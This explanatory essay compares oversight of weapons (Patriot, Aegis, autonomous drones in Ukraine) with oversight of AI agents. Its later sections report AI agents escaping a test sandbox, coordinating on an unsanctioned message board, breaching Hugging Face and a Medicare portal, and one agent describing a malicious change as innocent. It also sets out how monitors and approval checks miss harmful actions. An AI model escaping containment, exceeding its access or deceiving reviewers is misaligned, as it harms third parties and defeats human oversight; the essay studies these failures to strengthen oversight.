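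Centralising decisions also lengthens the queue for them. Suppose each of ten batteries needs a firing decision every two minutes on average, and each decision takes 10 seconds. An officer at one battery is busy about 8 per cent of the time, and a request waits about one second, by the queueing formula. If a single officer at headquarters makes the decisions for all ten, that officer is busy 83 per cent of the time, and a request waits 50 seconds on average. Several officers at headquarters could shorten the wait, but they would have to keep one another informed, which also takes time.

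The Air Force's decision in 2003 to reserve all Patriot shots for its own controllers had this drawback against ballistic missiles. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place 14 years later. Such restrictions make more sense against aircraft, which usually leave more time to decide and are more often friendly.

An enemy can lengthen the delay by jamming the links, or can destroy the centre. Shortly before the F-15Es were lost over Kuwait, an Iranian drone struck an American tactical operations centre at a Kuwaiti port and killed six soldiers. A backup headquarters elsewhere offers some protection, provided its staff have trained for the role and know how every weapon is set when they take over.

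Commanders also have to decide beforehand what a battery should do when it loses contact. If it must hold fire, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming its radio. If it may fire on its own judgment, it will act without central help when its picture of the airspace is worst. A compromise is to let it fire only at objects that are approaching it and moving faster than any friendly aircraft could. That rule would have spared the Tornado only if the system had measured the aircraft's speed correctly and the crew had checked the measurement.

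These delays hardly affect what a headquarters does before the shooting starts. Officers with several hours can compare the settings of every battery, keep weapons with conflicting rules apart, and make sure each unit has the flight plan. They could have told the Gettysburg which jets would be returning and insisted on testing its identification system. The argument for a trained central staff is much stronger for this work than for approving individual shots.

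### Smaller staffs and a new command

*Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff* (2025), a CSIS report, considers central staffs in which AI agents do much of the planning. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task, taking many actions on its own. The report compares several ways to organise such a staff and favours one in which people and agents continually respond to each other's work.

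A smaller headquarters would be harder to find and destroy, and agents might compare the settings of a hundred weapons faster than officers could. But junior officers learn what a sound plan looks like by doing routine planning. If agents take over that work, the staff may lose the practice they need to notice a bad plan, much as Bainbridge described for the operators of automated plants.

The Pentagon is also planning a headquarters for autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, an effort to set it up. A memo that Vincent obtained sets 1 October 2027 as the target for an initial capability. It describes the mission as integrating the armed forces and industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems and deliver combat power. The mission statement does not mention directing weapons in real time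 or watching for harmful interactions among them.

Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also create its own component command. According to the National Law Review, the president could establish the main command under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation and some of the powers Hegseth wants may require legislation.

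The public documents contain little about training. The memo set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for directing the services on robotics career fields and ratings (job specialities). According to the National Law Review, a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. It also reports that a Senate bill would give a similar command dedicated career fields, and that the Army has ordered an expansion of its own robotics career fields. Neither source gives a training standard for the command's staff or the length of their postings.

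## Limits set on the machines before the fighting starts

Officers preparing for a battle may have days to decide what their weapons should attack, while the crew supervising those weapons may have 13 seconds. The officers can use the extra time to build in limits on what the weapons may do. Whoever chooses these limits controls the attack in advance, and the weapons apply them at their own speed.

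Boulanin and colleagues divide the possible controls into three groups. Some restrict the weapon, for example by limiting the kinds of target it may attack. Others restrict its surroundings, either by allowing its use only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out during the operation. The rest let a person supervise the weapon and step in.

### What a limit can restrict

| Limit | Invented example | How it can fail |
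|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only armoured vehicles | The software mistakes a bus for one |
| Area | Only inside a square 2 km across | The weapon misjudges its own position |
| Duration | Only for the next 10 minutes | Civilians arrive within 10 minutes |
| Number of attacks | No more than two | Both attacks hit the wrong target |

A limit on target type requires the most foresight, because planners have to describe every legitimate target in terms that sensors can measure and exclude everything else. Limits on area, duration and number of attacks require less, since they cap the harm even from a mistake that nobody predicted. Suppose a weapon can attack every 30 seconds and has an unknown fault that makes it fire at ambulances. With enough ammunition, it could attack 120 times in an hour. A limit of two attacks would prevent all but the first two, but it would also restrict a properly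 working weapon to two legitimate targets.

A short duration also keeps the planners' information from going out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an empty area at random, about once every two hours. Then:

*chance that at least one enters = 1 − e^(−arrivals per hour × hours)*

The chance is 8 per cent for a weapon active for 10 minutes and 86 per cent for one active for four hours.

A limit on area works only if the weapon can determine its position. If a drone without satellite navigation drifts by 2 per cent of the distance it flies, it will be 100 metres off after 5 km and 4 km off after 200 km. An enemy who jams both satellite navigation and the control link can therefore make a drone leave its permitted area and stop its operator from recalling it. A time limit is more robust because it needs only an onboard clock.

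### Free, tight and hold

Air-defence commanders also set general permissions, which they can change as a battle develops. Under *weapons free*, a unit may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

The difference matters most for unidentified aircraft, which a battery may shoot at under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A commander might choose weapons free when no friendly aircraft are flying, and weapons tight when friendly jets are returning.

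When software identifies aircraft, these permissions protect friendly ones only as well as the software recognises them. In 2003, the Patriot system classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the jet would have counted as hostile under weapons tight. Weapons hold might not have saved it either, because the crew believed a missile was heading towards them.

### One rule aboard an Aegis ship

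Aegis crews can set much more specific limits in their doctrine statements. An invented statement might tell the ship to fire automatically at any object that:

1. is within 30 km and getting closer,
2. is flying below 300 metres,
3. is moving faster than 200 metres a second, and
4. sends no friendly or civilian code.

The statement might also allow at most four such engagements before the system has to ask the crew.

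In an ordinary case, a cruise missile approaches 20 metres above the sea at 280 metres a second. It meets all four conditions, so the ship fires without delay. An airliner at 10,000 metres fails the second and fourth conditions, so the ship does not fire at it.

Suppose a friendly jet returns from a mission with battle damage. It is flying low at 220 metres a second towards the carrier beside the ship, and a power failure has silenced its transponder, so it also meets all four conditions. The system applies the rule correctly and shoots down the jet, because the people who wrote the rule took low altitude, high speed and silence as signs of a missile and did not think of a damaged friendly jet.

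The crew could raise the speed in the third condition to 250 metres a second. That would spare this jet but not a faster one, and it would let through a missile flying at 240. They could instead forbid automatic fire in the corridor that returning aircraft use, but then an enemy could send missiles down it. A drone flying at 50 metres a second does not meet the rule, so the crew would need a second statement for slow targets, which a helicopter might also meet.

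The crew can reduce the danger by activating the statement only when they expect missiles and know that friendly aircraft are elsewhere. This again depends on good information, which the crew of the Gettysburg did not have.

### Acting unless someone objects

A crew can also let the system announce each attack and carry it out unless someone objects. This resembles the Navy's command by negation.

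Letting a supervisor veto attacks differs from requiring her approval mainly in what happens when she does not respond. Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, 10 of them wrong. The supervisor has time to judge 80 and always judges correctly, but 2 of the wrong ones are among the 20 she never reaches. If each attack needs her approval, none of those 20 goes ahead, and her side loses 18 justified attacks. If attacks go ahead unless she objects, all 20 happen, including the 2 wrong ones.

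Command by negation is the better choice when failing to fire is much worse than firing wrongly, as it may be for a ship under missile attack. It is a poor choice for bombing buildings, where a proposed strike that the operator misses can wait.

Between officers, the practice also involves two human judgments, because the subordinate has thought about the attack before announcing it. If a machine replaces the subordinate, the supervisor's decision whether to veto is the only human judgment of that particular attack. An investigator can then learn very little from the supervisor's silence, because the record is the same whether the supervisor agreed or was looking at another screen.

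### Directives written in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders set limits on an autonomous system before a battle by writing an "advance control directive" before they deploy it. The paper compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

To prepare a directive, a commander would work with the system in simulation. Engineers would slow down a fast system so that people could examine each of its decisions, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, so that they did not lose interest. The commander would consult experts and decide what the system should and should not do. For example, the commander might have to decide whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded boat if that would reveal the vessel's position.

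Devitt borrows a test of validity from medicine. A patient's directive carries more weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with doctors. Similarly, she thinks commanders can bear responsibility for a directive only if they were free to decide, had the relevant facts and could understand them. A commander who signs under pressure, or who has seen only selected test results, does not meet this standard.

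The main objection is that the commander may not foresee what happens. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that a machine cannot change its mind about what was agreed.

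This reply is only partly convincing. Restricting a machine makes its actions more predictable, but the same action can be right in one setting and disastrous in another. A weapon will carry out an outdated directive exactly, whereas a doctor given one can at least see that the patient's condition has changed. The simulations have the same weakness, since they include only the situations that somebody thought of in advance.

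### Certifying the weapon

Cummings, who flew F/A-18s for the US Navy before becoming a professor of robotics, argues in Technology and Society that real-time control is often the wrong thing to demand. A person who may abort a strike in its last seconds is under stress and has limited information, and even someone paying full attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react. She would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification".

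First, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it remains so. Second, the manufacturer and the armed forces prove through testing that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than people can in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

Cummings thinks that the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. The missile compares the ground below with stored images, a reliable method that does not involve machine learning. In 2019, she thought that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets fell far short. Her examples include software that recognised a school bus standing on a road but not one lying on its side, which is rare in traffic but common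 in war. Such software has improved since then, and it could eventually meet her standard, which is a comparison with people. She believes there would be an obligation to use any weapon that did.

Her standard is attractive because an outsider can check it. If people misidentify one target in 100, a weapon would have to pass about 300 trials without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does better. But the trials cover only conditions the testers chose. Suppose one mission in 50 involves conditions they left out, and the weapon makes a mistake in half of those missions. That alone produces one mistake per 100 missions, so a weapon with a perfect test record would be no better than a person.

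Cummings admits that engineers cannot predict how these systems will behave in unforeseen conditions. Certification also does little to prevent mistakes in choosing the target. A missile that flew exactly to its coordinates would still have hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. She accepts this, but thinks accountability is at least clear in such cases.

### Judgments spread over a system's life

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a chain of human judgments that begins long before a battle. Developers choose the training data, the algorithm and what the screen will show. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, against which targets and for how long. Operators guide and watch it, and end attacks that go wrong. On this view, operators may have the least control, though public debate tends to treat them as the ultimate safeguard.

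This describes the Patriot shootings well. Engineers had shaped the automatic mode's logic in the 1970s, commanders had decided to leave it on, and the crews had only moments to correct the result. The advice that lawyers should join a project while engineers are still choosing the data is also good, because a system trained on unrepresentative examples may systematically attack the wrong targets, and a commander's orders can't correct that.

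But a long chain does not guarantee that anyone foresaw the case that arose. According to the engineer whom Hawley quotes, Patriot's automatic mode inherited its logic from Safeguard, whose designers were planning for a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Good judgment about that threat did not protect a jet over Kuwait. Just Security concedes that no amount of testing can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts.

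A chain of judgments can also weaken responsibility. Developers may expect commanders to restrict the weapon's use, while commanders assume developers have tested it for the intended use. Developers could reduce this risk by stating in writing the conditions in which they have and have not tested the weapon, so that a commander who goes beyond the tested conditions does so knowingly.

### Stopping a weapon

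Planners will miss some cases, so operators also need a way to cancel an attack in progress, such as an abort command. Patriot operators can send one to an interceptor in flight, but the command helps only if someone recognises the mistake and the signal reaches the weapon before it hits.

A forced pause takes effect even if no one has recognised a mistake. The weapon stops after a set time or number of attacks and waits for a person to renew its permission, somewhat like the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. If a drone needs a renewal every 60 seconds and flies at 25 metres a second, it can travel at most 1.5 km after its last renewal before it has to stop attacking. But an enemy who blocks the renewals can disarm every such drone within a minute.

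A weapon that stops must do something safe next, and which action is safe depends on its surroundings. The US Navy found that a drone boat that idles can become an obstacle for other boats. A flying drone can return home, which may reveal where its operators are, or land, which may let the enemy capture it. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, flies itself to an emergency airfield if it loses its link to its operators. This makes sense for an expensive unarmed aircraft but would be pointless for a small drone built to destroy itself on impact.

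Designers can also let armed drones continue without the link. A drone might complete its attack on a truck that the operator had already selected. A person has then judged that target, though nobody can call off the attack if a child walks up to the truck. A drone might instead search an area and choose a truck by itself, in which case a person has judged only the limits set beforehand.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

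Jamming has made this choice urgent in Ukraine. Channel 24's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), citing an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment, reports that Ukrainian drones increasingly finish their missions after jamming cuts them off from their operators.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a June 2026 New Scientist report that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that the drones killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer.

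RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, which relays an Ars Technica article, adds that the drones were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched for targets by themselves. There was no live video or recording of the attack. Pilots later sent ordinary reconnaissance drones, which found a destroyed truck and the bodies of several soldiers.

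The evidence for this is thin because it rests on one man's account, which the Ukrainian government has not confirmed. The later flights could show that soldiers had died, but not whether the drones or one of the many other weapons in use on that front had killed them. Nor could they show what the ten drones had attacked and missed. Still, the account is plausible. The technology existed, and Kokhanovskyy called the test a one-off, which suggests he was not advertising a product. His present company had no connection with the test.

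If the account is accurate, the drones' limits on area and time were almost the only protection for people who were not Russian soldiers, because an order to destroy everything hardly limits the type of target. Such an order would be defensible only if the planners knew that no one but Russian soldiers was in the area and the drones stayed inside it.

Ukraine officially forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, and an officer quoted by RBC-Ukraine says that a person always gives the final command. Other statements are harder to square with this. Focus' *Тотальная война дронов* reports that operators still make the final decision, but also quotes the defence ministry as trusting algorithms with tasks up to the "autonomous" striking of targets. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says an operator guides a drone to an area, and the drone can then search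 for and identify the target by itself if contact is lost. The expert warns that on a 200-kilometre flight, an error could make such a drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians. Officials may be counting the decision to send the drone as the final human decision, which would make their claim true but much weaker than it sounds.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* relays a New York Times report in which Ukrainian investigators say the drone had no radio antenna and chose its final target itself. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage and could still read its object-recognition code.

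These investigators work for one side in the war, and object-recognition code does not prove how the drone chose this target. The missing antenna matters more, because without one nobody could have recalled the drone after launch.

### What a veto needs

To exercise a veto, a supervisor needs a working link, a stop button and a way to tell when to press it. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) says an interface should let the operator see what the system is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and change what it does (directability). She adds that the display should show the system's mode and when it is near the limits of the conditions it can handle, and should help the operator take over.

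The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons was less demanding. It required an interface that trained operators could readily understand, that gave traceable feedback on system status, and that had clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet these requirements without giving the operator any reason to doubt a particular target.

In the case of the damaged jet, a line showing that the aircraft had been sending a friendly code until two minutes earlier, or that it had taken off from the carrier, would help the officer decide. A screen that said only "track meets rule, firing in ten seconds" would be clear but nearly useless. The screen should also show how long the officer has left to veto the shot and, after a veto, whether the weapon received it.

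Puscas warns against confusing clarity with simplicity, because a simple display may hide what the system is doing. She uses the Vincennes as an example of a bad interface, though she wrongly writes that the airliner was moving away from the ship, when it was approaching. The sailors' consoles showed the correct altitude, so it was not enough to have the right number somewhere on a screen.

She also doubts that an interface alone can keep a supervisor ready to use the veto, since people who have nothing to do stop paying attention. She cites a British defence ministry study that suggests asking operators to search for particular objects or explore anomalies. This might keep them alert, but it takes up attention they may need for another weapon.

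### Adjusting autonomy to the mission

Commanders can vary the degree of autonomy over the course of a war. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a National Defense University essay, describes five levels. At the first, AI gathers data and makes recommendations. At the second, it also ranks the options, which can shape what people consider before they start to deliberate. At the third, it carries out limited tasks under supervision. At the fourth, it selects and acts within a defined set of missions. At the fifth, it directs itself in complex surroundings while people provide only strategic oversight.

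They argue that commanders should adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and its risks. People would be more involved in high-risk situations, while urgent ones could allow more autonomy with safeguards. The system would have to stop for human approval at defined escalation thresholds, and it would keep a log that investigators could examine. In their view, passive supervision and unclear responsibility are more dangerous than autonomy itself.

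Adjusting the level of autonomy makes sense when risk and urgency both support the same level. A drone clearing mines in an empty sea can have a lot of freedom, and an attack on a building in a city can wait for a careful review. But an unidentified aircraft closing on a warship near a civilian airport is both high-risk and urgent, and the proposal does not specify which should take priority. The ship could lose its only chance to fire while waiting at a mandatory checkpoint, but giving the system more autonomy could kill passengers if the aircraft is an airliner.

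Someone also has to decide beforehand what will trigger a change in the level of automation, which again requires foresight. If the trigger is the number of incoming missiles, an enemy could launch cheap decoys to push the system into its most automatic mode just as friendly jets return.

Supervisors have to notice when a system's level of autonomy changes. In 2003, the Patriot director's order to ready the launchers would have been harmless in one mode, but it fired a missile because the system was in another. Changing the level of autonomy during a battle would create more chances for the same mistake, unless the screen always shows the current level and what the next order will do.

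## Overseeing AI agents that act faster than people can review

Software companies now face a version of the problem that air-defence crews have had since the 1980s. An AI agent fixing a website fault may read dozens of files, change some, run tests and try again, all within a few minutes. The person who set the task can stay in the loop and approve each action, or on the loop and interrupt the agent if something looks wrong.

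A person supervising AI agents faces the same pressures of speed, number and interdependence as one supervising military systems. An agent can act every few seconds, and one person can start ten agents almost as easily as one. Agents that share files or a network can affect one another, as when one deletes a file that another needs. The limits on fan-out and the growth of queues apply to agents as well as to drones.

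### Agents for military staffs

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced a set of agents for its commanders. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The project builds partly on software from Palantir, whose technology underpins Maven.

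According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. That makes it a decision-support system, but a broad one. A Department of War project page describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. MeriTalk lists predictive targeting among the system's uses, and Defense One (2026) reports continuing concerns about how such agents are governed.

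The agents may need only seconds to produce an option, but a commander needs longer to judge it. If the agents produced one option a minute and an officer needed ten minutes to check each against the underlying intelligence, at least ten officers would have to review options continuously. The announcement includes a promise of testing and oversight but no figures for staffing or review time. Agent Network is too new to have a track record, so the best evidence about how people review agents' work comes from programming.

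### Twice as much code

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The table covers the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

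| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. On these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved twice as many as before without comment.

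He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the drop in the table means the share left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. It should have risen if weaker review had let through many more bad changes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts miss many defects and do not show whether code will be hard to maintain. People also have to notice a fault before they can undo it, and they were now reading a smaller share of the code.

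The study cannot rule out a more favourable interpretation, that much of the earlier review was unnecessary. Reviewers did still scrutinise AI's work. AI-written pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging.

Other studies also had mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than pull requests from people, although the agents' requests merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI received no explicit review before they closed.

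*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor. The review rate was far lower for what the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once. It was under 30 per cent overall and about 40 per cent among repositories active throughout. The same group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents explain at most part of the difference.

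### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests, and suggests that many were clicking by reflex.

The approval rate alone does not prove this. If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 per cent of requests, but so will a user who reads nothing and rejects 3 per cent at random. Telling the two users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

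Anthropic therefore ran a test much like the one suggested earlier, in which a commander plants known false targets in a target list. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's screening software blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

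This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97 per cent figure, but it may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also testing its own product and arguing for a change it wanted to make. The software's error rate on harmless commands matters too, because software that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. Anthropic does not report that rate, though it says one customer saw a block in about 10 per cent of sessions.

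Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval. People may reject a safe plan because they want something different, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that people think harder about one plan than about the fiftieth command. The commander of the 100-robot swarm similarly chose a play instead of directing each robot.

Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Requiring people to approve every command can therefore lead them to stop reviewing commands themselves.

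### Seventy thousand messages

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in about five days. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

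A person who spent ten seconds on each of the agents' messages and files would need 194 hours to read them all. The agents posted about every six seconds on average, so even a reader who never slept would have fallen behind. Ten seconds is optimistic, since about 6,000 of the items were files and METR found the messages hard to interpret without context. METR's investigators also had about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, which were far longer. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

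However, OpenAI's staff had several warnings that did not require reading 70,000 messages, so the volume of messages does not fully explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner. This timeline comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advise that they do not need to stop it. |
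| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI's staff to investigate. |
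| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and stops the tests. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, responders had correctly traced the activity and had time to think, but the test continued. OpenAI adds that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although another team had noticed one in May. As with the officer who doubted the Belgrade target, the people with the relevant knowledge did not make the decision.

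Links between the agents also made the danger harder to see. The agents had separate tasks but used a shared internal service as a message board. METR estimates that one agent, acting as a coordinator, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Someone who studied the agents one by one, without reading the board, could easily have missed how organised they were.

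Many agents also had the same reason to misbehave. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so they could go wrong together, as weapons with a shared fault can.

### Eighty-four days to send an email

OpenAI took much longer to learn about another agent. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

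On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI emailed the agency that ran the portal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, staff checked that inbox once a day. They saw the email about a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

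At most 55 days of this delay came from the difficulty of finding one agent's actions among billions of runs. OpenAI already knew about those actions during the other 29 days, so a better monitor would not have shortened that part of the delay.

### Ways to review less

Reviewers who cannot keep up with every action have several alternatives, which an organisation can combine.

| Response | What it saves | How it can fail |
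|---|---|---|
| A person approves only risky actions | Time spent on routine ones | A dangerous action looks routine |
| A person checks a random sample | Most of the reading | A single bad action escapes |
| Software monitors every action | Nearly all the reading | It misses some harm and raises false alarms |
| The agent has fewer permissions | Watching for what it cannot do | The restrictions have a gap, or they block useful work |
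| The agent pauses when in doubt | Deciding at the agent's speed | Nobody orders the pause in time |

Claude Code's auto mode combines monitoring with selective approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans. Screening software lets routine commands through and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve its actions.

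The person therefore takes over when the agent is already having trouble, possibly after a long stretch without watching it. Bainbridge thought automation left operators badly prepared for this situation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Sampling works well for faults that repeat. Checking a random one in 20 actions gives only a 5 per cent chance of catching a single bad action, but a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one of 50. METR estimated that about 60 per cent of the items on the agents' message board on the afternoon of 11 July related to the attack. Someone who read ten at random would probably have seen several that did, but they would have needed to know the board existed and to understand what they read.

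Restricted permissions, like the limits on area and time that commanders set for weapons, work without anyone's attention. A common form is the sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. OpenAI's agents were also in a sandbox, but it was connected to a shared service. The company has since narrowed such connections and added separate layers of isolation, so that one gap should not be enough for an agent to get out.

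OpenAI also now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because staff did not think they needed to stop it. Thirty minutes is still long enough for agents to post about 280 more items at the message board's average rate.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It makes this claim in hindsight, and an alert alone was not enough on 27 June. The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the earlier warning.

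### Checking the monitor

With an automatic monitor, people check whether the monitor judges an agent's actions correctly instead of judging most of those actions themselves. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions and 500 harmless ones. A person then has to examine 590 actions instead of 100,000.

But automation bias can recur if the person relies too much on the monitor. The person never sees the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed and may take the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well, which is an omission error. If the monitor also outputs explanations for its verdicts, the person may accept a wrong explanation, which is a commission error. Conversely, because about five in six alarms are false, the person may start dismissing them all.

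The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had this problem themselves. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. To get through the transcripts, they used agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators report that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent".

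The analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change as innocent, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

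Copies of one model are not independent reviewers, and neither were the Belgrade reviewers, who relied on the same database. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack.

The investigators knew the analysts were unreliable and checked what they could, so they were not biased in the usual sense. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without the analysts. An organisation that used a similar monitor every day and rarely found a mistake would find it harder to stay as wary.

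In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the screening software missed. The software missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands, but the experiment did not test this.

Planted errors can also measure how much a monitor misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic says its software's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after improvements. Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, so the miss rate in everyday use may differ.

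### How far the comparison with weapons goes

Supervisors of AI agents and of weapons both face more decisions than they can review carefully, and both oversee identical systems that can fail at the same time. But software mistakes are often reversible. On the 0–10 scale that Anthropic used to grade harm, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting records from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A company can reserve careful review for actions at the top of the scale, where a strike that kills people would also belong. Late review is also more useful for software than for weapons. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident too late to prevent the access, but the discovery let the agency start repairing the weakness.

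Companies also have more control over their pace than militaries do. In the study by He and colleagues, an executive had chosen the developers' target, and OpenAI could stop its tests without suffering combat losses. The Pentagon can decide how many options its agents produce, but an enemy partly determines how quickly commanders must choose among them.

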